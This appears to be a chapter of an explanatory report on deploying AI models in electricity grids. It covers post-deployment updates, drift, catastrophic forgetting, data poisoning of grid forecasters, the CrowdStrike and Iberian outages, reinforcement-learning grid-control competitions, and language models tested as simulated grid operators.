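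## What changes when a model updates after deployment

The inverter update in Texas was a deliberate change with a known date, so investigators could ask what it had fixed. An AI model can change in service without anyone deciding on the change or checking the result. People can validate some kinds of change much more easily than others.

### Four ways a deployed model can change

The most familiar way to update a deployed model is approved retraining, in which engineers collect newer data, train a new version, test it and decide whether to put it into service. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month for two of its datasets, using the latest month of data to check them and all earlier data for training. A utility could follow the same schedule and have an engineer approve each version. If a program puts each version into service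 without that approval, the process is automatic retraining, which is a dynamic update.

A program can also retrain a model when the model's errors grow, rather than on fixed dates. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) tested a system that stores the readings its current model handles badly. Once it has stored 3,000 or 5,000 of them, the system retrains the model and replaces the running version. Over about 570 days, it replaced each forecasting model an average of 5.5 to 13.5 times, depending on the training method. Nobody approved the replacements, and the paper lists human feedback on when to update as future work.

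Online learning goes further and alters the model with every new batch of data, which may be a single reading.

The last way involves no action by the utility. Some models run on a vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace them at any time. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a model update can alter the recommendation an operator sees without going through the utility's change process. A vendor may also switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier. The vendor has probably tested the new version, but not on this utility's grid. Heymann and colleagues' rule is about systems that adjust themselves, so it doesn't clearly cover replacement by a vendor. A utility should still treat the replacement as a dynamic update until its own staff have validated the new model, because its existing test results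 are for the old one.

### One online-learning step

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), by researchers at the French power company EDF, describes an online-learning method for forecasting electricity demand. The method starts from an additive model whose inputs include temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand. The shape of each input's effect stays fixed, but after every new reading, a standard method called the Kalman filter adjusts a multiplier on each effect.

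One multiplier is enough to show how this works:

forecast = θ × f

Here f is the original model's forecast, and θ starts at 1. Suppose f is 60 gigawatts, but actual demand turns out to be 54. The error is 54 − 60 = −6 gigawatts, and the filter moves θ in proportion to it:

gain = P × f ÷ (P × f² + σ²)

new θ = old θ + gain × error

Here σ is the typical size of random errors, and P measures the uncertainty in θ. If random errors are about 1 gigawatt and θ is uncertain by about 1%, then σ² is 1 and P is 0.0001. The gain is 0.0044, θ falls to 0.974, and the next forecast for the same conditions is 58.4 gigawatts. If θ is instead uncertain by 10%, P is 0.01, θ falls to 0.903 in a single step, and the next forecast is 54.2 gigawatts.

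After each step, the filter lowers P because the reading has reduced the uncertainty, then adds a small amount back to allow for gradual change. Without that allowance, P would keep shrinking and the model would almost stop adapting.

The calculation is the same whether demand really fell to 54 gigawatts or a faulty data link dropped 6 gigawatts from the total. An engineer who checked the reading before the filter used it would catch the bad link. Alternatively, the software could wait for someone to approve the new θ before using it. Obst and colleagues use a separate model for each half-hour of the day, with ten multipliers each, so an engineer would have to review 480 numbers every day. That is feasible with good charts. It would be pointless for a neural network with 11,000 weights, because nobody could tell a good change from a bad one by looking.

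Engineers could also approve a range in advance, for example by letting each multiplier move by up to 10% and requiring approval for any larger change. Ten multipliers have 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, and for any given inputs the most extreme forecasts come from these combinations. Engineers can therefore test the limits of the range before the model goes into service. Changes within the range are still dynamic updates, but people know in advance how large they can be.

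### What happens to a model that nobody updates

A frozen model can't learn from a bad reading, but it is exposed to drift. The French lockdown of March 2020 caused extreme drift. Obst and colleagues trained their models on data up to August 2019. When businesses closed, electricity demand dropped and its daily pattern began to resemble a Saturday's. EDF's usual kind of model kept overestimating demand, even though the previous day's demand was one of its inputs, and experts had to correct its forecasts by hand. The table gives the average percentage error.

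| Forecaster | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive, not told of the lockdown | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive, told when the lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mix of all forecasters | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The adaptive models recovered much faster, partly with human help. Online learning alone cut the first month's error by 1.17 percentage points. People cut it by another 0.93 points by marking the date on which behaviour changed. In the worked example, this is equivalent to making P large on that day so that the multipliers can change quickly. The mix also included a forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday. It was worse than the frozen model on its own, but it improved the average because it erred in the opposite direction from the others.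 Obst and colleagues had data for the whole period and used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a control room in March 2020 would probably have done somewhat worse.

Demand shifted again during the European energy crisis, when the French authorities and high prices encouraged people to save electricity. According to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), French demand between 4 October 2022 and 1 March 2023 averaged 10.6% less than expected from the temperature and time of year. The grid operator RTE estimated the winter's drop at 9%. A forecasting model that relied on those inputs and on people's earlier habits would have been about as far off as the one in the worked example. Researchers have since used this period to test adaptive forecasting, for example in *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024).

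A study by He and colleagues found drift without any national emergency. They used 23 months of quarter-hourly data from 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers on a regional grid. A model trained on the first 104 days had a typical error of 3.7% of capacity at first and 15.7% over the next 570 days. Much of this increase is unsurprising, since 104 days don't cover all the seasons. However, the error of a model trained on everything except the last month also rose, from 4.1% to 14.2%, when tested on that month. He and colleagues attribute this to a change in how power depends on the weather and calendar inputs.

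*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) offers further evidence for continuous updating. It reports 3,933 simulations on artificial data and on records of network intrusions and loan defaults. When a simple linear model learned from every new case, no schedule of full retraining did meaningfully better than never retraining. The choice of schedule made a difference of 15 to 55 percentage points in accuracy after the data drifted if the model stayed frozen between retrainings. But the simulations supplied the correct answer immediately after every prediction.

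That condition should largely decide whether to allow automatic updates. A demand-forecasting model receives the actual demand within the hour, so it can safely adapt within tested limits and should not be frozen. A model that labels grid states safe or unsafe almost never receives the correct label during operation. It still drifts when a region adds batteries or replaces its inverters, but without correct labels, engineers cannot see its errors growing. They have to run new simulations of the changed grid, retrain the model on them and approve the result.

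### How long a test result lasts

A model that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. By the rule of three, showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 decisions takes about 300,000 decisions without a failure, or almost three years of operation. If the model is updated every month, each version makes only about 8,760 decisions. A month without a failure shows only that the version's failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ 8,760, or about 1 in 2,900. With daily updates, each version makes 288 decisions, and a day without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 96.

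A faultless combined record across all versions is reasonable evidence that the process for producing updates works, but weak evidence about any particular version. Thirty-six months without an error contain 315,360 decisions, which puts the average failure rate of those versions below about 1 in 105,000. However, one of the 36 versions could have had a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and still have been more likely than not to make no errors in its month. The record is even weaker evidence about the next version, which may have learned from data unlike any before.

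Stored test cases help more. Simulating 300,000 grid states takes weeks of computing time, but once the correct labels exist, a new version of a neural network can work through them in minutes. Every update should have to pass such a test, which software can run without delaying anything. But the stored labels describe the grid as it was. If engineers are updating the model because the grid has changed, some of the labels are now wrong, likely the ones that matter. The test also loses value with repeated use, because a program that keeps retraining until a version passes will eventually find one that fits those particular cases, whether or not it is accurate on others.

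### Forgetting rare conditions

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. When it trains on a new batch of data, the training program adjusts those weights to reduce the error on that batch. Nothing in the calculation protects what the network had learned about conditions missing from the batch, so it can lose that knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network updated over several mild winters may do worse on a severe cold spell than it did when it was new.

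There are two main remedies. Replay mixes old cases into each new batch. The other remedy adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

training loss = error on new data + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier performance depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) presents a neural network that calculates power flows, and uses both remedies to adapt it to new grids and stressed conditions.

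He and colleagues compared six variants on their 95 power series. After the last update, they ran each model on the first 104 days again and measured how much its error had grown since it was new. They also measured its error in the final month, which none of the models had trained on.

| Update method | Increase in error on the first 104 days | Error in the final month (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
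| No updates | 0% | 16.5% |
| Weight penalty | 206% | 14.0% |
| Weight penalty with recent familiar cases | 208% | 13.5% |
| Replay of random old cases | 108% | 15.9% |
| Replay of cases from recent updates | 193% | 16.1% |
| Replay weighted towards the newest updates | 212% | 15.8% |
| Replay of artificial cases generated by earlier versions | 34% | 15.2% |

Every method showed forgetting, and in most cases it was severe. An increase of 206% means that the error roughly tripled. The weight penalty is supposed to prevent this, but the study's version gradually relaxes its protection of older knowledge. The two methods that used it still made the best forecasts for the final month. He et al. conclude that better retention doesn't guarantee better forecasts when conditions are changing.

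That conclusion is fair for the month tested. But the data cover about three and a half weeks less than two years, so the final month falls at a different time of year from the first 104 days. If updating had made a model less accurate in the conditions of those early days, the test would not have shown it. The study also chose the settings for each series using data from the whole update period, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. Even with this advantage, updating reduced the error in the final month by between 2% and 18%. A grid operator who cares most about rare conditions may reasonably give up an improvement of that size to keep a model that still works in a severe winter. The operator could also run the old version alongside the new one and compare them whenever unusual weather is forecast.

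### When outputs shape the next training data

Operators act on forecasts, and their actions change the readings the model learns from. Suppose a model predicts that demand on a hot evening will reach 70 gigawatts. The operator pays large consumers to cut their use by 2 gigawatts, and the meters record 68. The forecast was right about demand without the cuts, but an online-learning step treats the difference as an error and weakens the model's response to heat. After several such evenings, the model predicts 68 gigawatts, so the operator doesn't ask for cuts and demand reaches 70.

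The model would then learn from that evening and raise its forecast again, so its forecasts could alternate between good and bad instead of steadily improving. Engineers can break the loop by adding the 2 gigawatts back to the reading before the model trains on it. This works if the operator records the cuts and they were as large as promised. The correction is much harder when consumers watch the published forecasts and reduce their use without being asked, because nobody measures what they would otherwise have used.

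A model that classifies grid states has a related problem. When it labels a state unsafe, the operator reduces the flow on the affected line, and nobody finds out whether the label was right. If the model is later trained on operating records, states of this kind will appear never to have led to trouble. The pneumonia data was misleading in the same way, because intensive care had kept the asthma patients alive. Labels from simulations avoid the problem, since a simulation can show what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

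### False data in the training set

Updating a model after deployment gives attackers more opportunities for data poisoning, which means putting false data into the training set. Poisoning affects every output until someone retrains the model on clean data, whereas altering the inputs of a running model affects only the outputs that depend on those inputs. Attackers have one opportunity to poison a model that is trained once and frozen, twelve a year if it is retrained monthly, and a continuous opportunity if it learns online.

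Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three neural networks that predict the cheapest generator outputs that keep a grid secure. They used 200 samples from a test grid of 200 buses and altered the demand figures by up to 75%, in the direction that would mislead each network most. The first network relies only on a penalty for breaking the grid's limits, the second corrects its answer in small steps, and the third converts every answer into one that satisfies the limits exactly. In the table, the cost gap is the average distance from the lowest possible cost, and the limit gap is the average distance from the nearest solution that respects all limits, in the study's own units.

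| Network design | Cost gap before | Cost gap after | Limit gap before | Limit gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for broken limits | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| Step-by-step correction | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| Exact conversion | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate network before the attack was the worst one afterwards. The design with exact limits became more expensive to follow but never proposed an unworkable dispatch. This is a good reason to build hard limits into a model instead of hoping that it will learn them. The size of the damage is less informative because Agah and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the data well and roughly knew the network's design. They also thought that operators would find 75% changes hard to notice because most of the figures in their dataset were small. A utility that compared its training file with its own meter records would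 notice much smaller changes.

Poisoning also works on models that anyone can read. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates attacks on a linear-regression demand forecaster by raising or lowering a random share of the historical readings. It cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts as one reason for concern. If an attacker lowers 20% of the readings by 20%, the average reading falls by 4%, and every forecast falls by roughly the same percentage. At a demand of 50 gigawatts, the forecast would be about 2 gigawatts too low, which is more than the output of a large power station. The study proposes a fitting method that is less sensitive to such outliers.

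Automatic retraining can make the problem worse if it concentrates on data the model predicts badly. The system that He and colleagues tested collects these readings and trains on them, which is sensible when demand has changed. But the model also predicts false readings badly, so they go into the next training batch too. The system cannot distinguish an attack or a broken sensor from a real change in demand. Someone who knows the grid often could, by checking a second meter or asking whether a factory has closed.

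### One vendor's update at many utilities

A bad update to a model that one utility trained for itself affects only that utility, but an update to a vendor's model that many utilities use can introduce the same fault in all of them on the same day. Utilities then can't count on neighbouring grids for help.

The clearest example of such an update didn't involve AI. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows computers, sent out a small configuration file to help detect a new kind of attack. Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) by CISA, the US government's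 cybersecurity agency. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of file, which listed 21 input fields, and the software on the computers, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm as long as the files accepted any value in the 21st field, as all 12 automated test cases and the four files released in March and April did. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. The program that checked new files approved it because that program also assumed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's engineers counted the earlier releases as a reason to trust the new file, although those releases had been harmless only because none of them used the faulty part.

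CrowdStrike already had a careful process for releasing new versions of its main software. It tested them on its own computers and then with early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files bypassed this process because CrowdStrike regarded them as data rather than code. Its AI models were part of the main software and went through the staged process. A utility could easily make the same mistake with a neural network, because the network's weights are also a file of numbers. If its change control covered only program code, the utility could deploy a completely different model without review.

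Electricity supply was largely unaffected. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) reports that no electric utility suffered a physical impact and only a few had IT problems. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, told Public Power Current that day that its grid operations had not been affected. A commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, credits the rule that US utilities must test updates before installing them, which prevents them from accepting automatic updates. This can't be the full explanation, because CrowdStrike's settings at the time gave customers no control over when these files arrived. Utilities that escaped may have kept their control systems off the internet or used another product. The commentary also notes that control centres have backups and practise switching to them.

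### Safeguards around an update

Version pinning means running one exact version of a model until someone approves another. To do this properly, engineers have to record the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, and the thresholds that turn a score into a decision. Pinning prevents silent replacement, but it doesn't prevent drift or correct faults that the pinned version already has. The data feeding the model can also still change, for example when a weather service upgrades its forecasts. For a hosted model, the utility needs a contract that guarantees fixed versions and requires the vendor to give notice before withdrawing one. The utility can also send the same test inputs every day and look for changes in the output. This is easy with a forecaster that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so the utility would have to repeat each test many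 times and compare the range of answers.

Before a new version takes over, engineers can run it on live data and log its outputs while the old version stays in charge. This catches crashes, wrong units and poor performance under current conditions. Disagreements between the versions are especially useful. If a new stability model disagrees with the old one on one verdict in 1,000, and each gives one verdict every five minutes, a month produces about nine disagreements, and engineers can run a full simulation of each. Comparing the versions won't reveal errors they share. The trial will also miss most rare conditions. A kind of storm that comes once every two years has about a 4% chance of falling within a one-month trial, so engineers should also replay data from past storms. A parallel run can't reveal feedback loops either, because nobody acts on the new version's outputs.

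A staged release lets the new version act in only a small part of the system at first. Suppose a company controls 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. If an update wrongly switches them all on, it adds 700 megawatts of demand, but a first stage of 1% would add only 7 megawatts. After its outage, CrowdStrike adopted this method for its configuration files, with a waiting period between stages, and let customers control when they receive the files. The waiting matters as much as the stages, because a fault that appears only in the evening peak will go unnoticed if every stage is over by noon. A small stage also can't show effects that depend on scale. For example, 100,000 chargers that all respond to a dip in frequency in the same way could make the frequency swing, even though a thousand are harmless. Some models, such as a forecaster for a whole country, exist in only one copy, so they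 can't be updated in one part of the system first. If the official forecast is an average of several models, as ERCOT's battery forecast is, engineers can instead give the new version a small weight and raise it gradually.

Drift alarms monitor a deployed model either by comparing its predictions with what actually happened or by checking whether its inputs still look like the training data. The second method works even when nobody knows the correct answer, so it suits stability models. But it misses changes in how the grid responds to the same conditions. For example, a manufacturer might alter the settings of thousands of inverters while the measurements still look the same.

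Alarms are also hard to tune. In Dasari's simulations of models that stay frozen between retrainings, a statistical alarm often missed gradual drift, while a simple error threshold used up most of the permitted retrainings on random noise before the drift began. Retraining on a fixed schedule beat both when the drift was sudden or gradual, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. The alarms did better only when old conditions kept returning. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which covers forecasting the capacity that computer systems need, finds instead that retraining after an alarm was usually about as accurate as retraining every month, though in one case the alarm triggered retraining before there was enough new data to learn from. Neither study used power data. These results suggest that an alarm should alert an engineer and supplement a regular schedule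 rather than replace either.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found similar difficulties across many industries in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants didn't know how to tell when a model had become stale, and they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act on a change in performance. Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or missing. Participants also struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they went live. The publication is mainly about generative AI, such as language models, and lists more problems than solutions. Grid operators have an advantage with demand forecasts, because they can soon check each one against meter readings, but they have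 no such ready check for stability models.

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model, is the quickest remedy for a bad update, but it works only if someone has noticed the fault and the earlier version is still available. With online learning there may be thousands of earlier versions, so the software has to save copies regularly and record which data went into each. Otherwise, if an attacker began feeding the model false data at an unknown time, nobody can tell which copies are clean. The engineers also have to remove the false data from the training store, or the next retraining will bring the fault back.

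Rollback can't undo what a model has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had crashed couldn't receive the correction, and people had to restart them and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of them were back online. A dispatch model that has tripped a line or drained the batteries leaves the grid in a state that the previous version may never have encountered. The previous version may also have become less accurate as conditions changed, particularly if the operator replaced it for that reason. Operators therefore need a fallback that doesn't depend on any version of the model, such as a conventional forecast or the full simulation, and they have to keep it up to date while the model is in use.

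## What happens when a model's output acts directly on the grid

A wrong forecast or a bad update can cause physical harm only when a person or system acts on it. With automation, the output goes straight to the equipment, as when an AI system adjusts the reactive power of inverters in real time.

### One pass through a control loop

Take a solar farm of 100 megawatts whose inverters follow a neural network's commands. The inverters can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, or inject it, which raises the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars. On a high-voltage grid, the effect is roughly

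change in voltage (%) = 100 × reactive power (megavars) ÷ short-circuit strength (megavolt-amperes)

Short-circuit strength measures how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at that point. If it is 1,000, each megavar moves the voltage by 0.1%. Suppose that on a sunny day with little demand, the voltage would be 7% above its design value without the farm's help. With a fast controller, one pass might go like this:

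1. A meter measures the voltage over a few cycles of the current, which takes about 0.05 seconds.
2. The network combines this reading with the farm's output, and perhaps with readings from nearby substations, and calculates that the farm should absorb 30 megavars. This takes a few thousandths of a second.
3. A plant controller divides the 30 megavars among the inverters and sends out the commands, which takes about 0.1 seconds.
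4. Each inverter shifts the timing of its current relative to the voltage, within a few hundredths of a second.
5. The voltage falls to 4% above its design value for every plant and consumer nearby. The meter reads the new value, and the next pass begins.

Suppose the network gets the sign wrong and commands the farm to inject 30 megavars. The error has no physical effect until step 4, when the voltage climbs to 10% above its design value. Software has about a tenth of a second to block the command, which is too little time for a person to react.

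If one bad reading caused the error, the next pass may correct it a fifth of a second later. If the fault is in the network itself, the next pass may be no better, because the training data probably included few examples of such a high voltage. If the relay protecting the farm's equipment is set to allow one second at this voltage, the loop has about five passes to recover before the relay disconnects the farm and the grid loses 100 megawatts.

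Unlike a weather forecast, a controller's output changes what it measures next, in this case the grid's voltage, so its errors can build on each other. Some control loops are slow enough for people to review the model's recommendations, but reviewers don't always catch bad ones.

### Why engineers trust relays and governors

The grid already depends on relays and governors that act without human approval. Engineers trust these devices for reasons that mostly don't apply to neural networks.

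Each device has a narrow function. The two possible errors for a line relay are disconnecting a healthy line and failing to disconnect a faulty one. Planners prepare for the first with the N-1 rule and for the second with backup relays. The logic is also fixed, and anyone responsible for the device can look up its settings.

A conventional inverter controller, for example, follows a curve that links voltage to reactive power. It might do nothing until the voltage is 2% too high, then absorb steadily more reactive power until it reaches 30 megavars at 6%. Because the curve has only one input, an engineer can cover everything it can do with about 400 tests, going from 80% to 120% of the design voltage in steps of 0.1%. A neural network with 20 inputs, tested at only ten values each, would need 10²⁰ tests. Manufacturers also sell the same relay designs to many utilities for many years, which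 gives people many chances to discover a design fault.

All this is good reason to trust one device, but much weaker reason to trust thousands of devices that respond to each other through the grid. Two recent failures, neither caused by AI, show the difference.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power shortly after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The timeline below is based on the panel's briefing on its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and on Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the full report.

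| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which stops the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar ramps down or disconnects. Voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW. |
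| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several more provinces disconnect, 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects. |

The operators had less than a minute between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection. The collapse then took 27 seconds.

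Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.2, so a plant that cuts its output by 500 megawatts absorbs about 100 megavars less. The controllers were following their settings exactly, but the lost absorption pushed the voltage up when it was already rising. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to hold the voltage down also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

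When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. That raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. There was almost no margin to prevent this, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some relays were set to trip earlier or without delay. The trade website Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules. It also reports that the operators' calculations that morning had shown the grid to be N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component. That offers little protection against a cascade in which each loss causes the next.

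Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, worked as designed. But engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and cutting off customers restores the balance. It was the wrong response to this failure because cutting off customers also reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, quotes the panel's finding that the peninsula would have lost synchronism even with much more of the inertia that spinning generators provide.

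Manual control was also part of the problem. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which operators connected and disconnected by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Two of the panel's recommendations would make the grid more automatic. The reactors would be controlled automatically, and generators would respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor.

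### The loss of 1,500 megawatts of data centres

On 10 July 2024, at about seven in the evening, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Relays disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, because most faults on overhead lines are brief. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Together the six dips lasted about a third of a second.

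During those 82 seconds, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, found that all of it came from data centres, whose own equipment had switched them to backup power. Many data centres count voltage dips and typically move to backup generators after three within a minute, then stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

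No device was faulty. The relays cleared every fault correctly, the reconnection equipment followed its programmed sequence, and the counters registered three dips. The engineers who programmed the reconnection sequence and those who chose the counting rule had apparently not considered how the two would interact. A counter set to act on three dips within a minute would not have acted if the third dip had come more than a minute after the first.

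The effects on the grid were mild. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage. NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres, and it has grown. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line, in Northern Virginia, led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts. The resulting rise in voltage led a second group to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. According to PJM, total demand on its grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

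The second wave in 2026 is more worrying because the first group's protective action triggered it. The same thing happened with generators in Spain. In both cases, hundreds of devices with separate owners reacted to the same voltage and so behaved like one large machine, whose loss nobody had planned for.

### How many good controllers make one bad one

Simple arithmetic shows how controllers that work well alone can fail together. Suppose N identical inverters read the same voltage. Each absorbs k megavars for every per cent by which the voltage is too high, and each megavar lowers the voltage by s per cent. If the voltage would be D per cent too high without any control, and is dₙ per cent too high on pass n, then on the next pass

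dₙ₊₁ = D − N × k × s × dₙ

Let D be 3, k be 0.5 and s be 0.1. With ten inverters, N × k × s is 0.5. The excess goes from 3% to 1.5%, 2.25% and 1.9%, and settles at 2%. With thirty inverters, N × k × s is 1.5, and the excess goes from 3% to −1.5%, 5.25%, −4.9% and 10.3%. The inverters overcorrect together, first in one direction and then in the other, and the swings grow until relays start disconnecting equipment.

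In this example the limit is 20 inverters, where N × k × s equals 1. Real inverters don't all act at the same instant, which helps, but there is still a limit that no test of a single inverter would reveal.

With a conventional controller, an engineer can read the strength of the response, k, off the response curve and work out how many inverters a region can take. A neural network's response can vary in strength with every combination of inputs, and it may be strong for combinations nobody tested. Training can also favor a strong response, because that gets the best results on a simulated grid where the network is the only controller. If the developer then installs the network in thirty places, the combined response may be too strong for the grid.

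Controllers that aren't copies of each other can also act in unison. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart grid in which AI agents that trade electricity begin to follow one another, making the market unstable. This is a scenario, not a measurement, but prices can coordinate devices just as voltage does. If 100,000 home batteries all start charging when the price drops below the same threshold, they add their demand to the grid together even if they run different software.

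### The "Learning to run a power network" competitions

Most of what researchers know about AI in direct control of a grid comes from simulation. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), much of the work follows "Learning to run a power network", a series of competitions that RTE and its partners launched. Many entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and adjusts a neural network to score higher.

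*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition of the competition, which had about 100 participants. The agents ran part of a standard test grid through 24 simulated weeks, making one decision every five minutes. They could switch lines on and off, rearrange connections inside substations, or change how much power plants produced. They had more than 70,000 possible switching actions and a continuous range of production changes to choose from. Changing production cost much more than switching.

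Under the rules, an agent could rearrange only one substation per step and could not act on the same equipment again within 15 minutes. Before acting, it could simulate the action's immediate effect on the current state of the grid, but it could not see future demand or faults. An artificial opponent disconnected lines at unpredictable times.

Agents failed by letting an overload spread. If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically and its flow moved to other lines, which could then overload too. The run ended as soon as any customer lost power. This rule is stricter than real grid operation, where operators can cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest.

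The 2021 edition also tested whether agents could tell when they were about to fail. An agent could send an alarm to an imaginary operator, but each alarm used up part of an attention budget that refilled by one alarm every 16 hours. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and it scored highest at 35 minutes. An agent that got through a week without a failure received 100 points, and one that failed without warning lost 200. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid the other 70%. Marot and colleagues chose this design because they expected operators, not autonomous agents, to stay in charge for the foreseeable future.

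Agents have improved since then. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method known for mastering chess and Go, which searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days, the basic version at its best kept the grid running for an average of 7,486 steps, about two days short of the full 28 days. A strong earlier agent averaged 7,403 steps, and a modified version of the new agent did better than both.

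A good part of this success comes from hand-written rules. *RL2Grid* (2025) tested three standard learning methods on a small grid of 14 buses. Without such rules, they kept the grid running for 7%, 17% and 74% of the time. Adding a rule that leaves the grid alone while it is in no danger raised these figures to 86%, 56% and 99%. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses an adaptation of the winning entry from the 2023 competition as a benchmark. This adaptation also combines earlier methods with hand-written safety rules.

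*RL2Grid* also found that agents trained with the grid's limits as constraints broke those limits more severely than agents trained without them, perhaps because the constrained problem is harder to learn. Developers therefore can't assume that training an agent with a limit will make it stay within that limit.

### Language models as grid operators

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to give language models control of simulated grids. The model receives a text description of the problem, calls tools such as a power-flow calculator, and proposes actions. These tests often use small models that fit on a single computer, so the error rates are a better guide to the kinds of failure to expect than to what the strongest current models could do.

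A language model without special training often proposes physically unworkable actions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), the full power-flow calculation failed for such a model's actions in half of the scenarios, meaning that it found no workable state for the grid. Further training on good examples reduced the failures to a small fraction, but an ordinary neural network trained for the same task failed least often.

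*FLARE* (2026) asked five open models to restore power on a local network after a fault, with incomplete information. A separate program checked every proposal and rejected 15,706, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. About half of the rejected proposals involved overloaded equipment. None of the unsafe actions took effect. This is strong evidence that the check is valuable, and it suggests that none of these models should have operated a switch without one.

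Results vary greatly between models. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one model cleared every violation on every test network. Another had the same tools and instructions but almost never used its option to cut demand, and its success rate was low. If a vendor swapped one for the other without telling the utility, the swap would change how the utility's grid is run.

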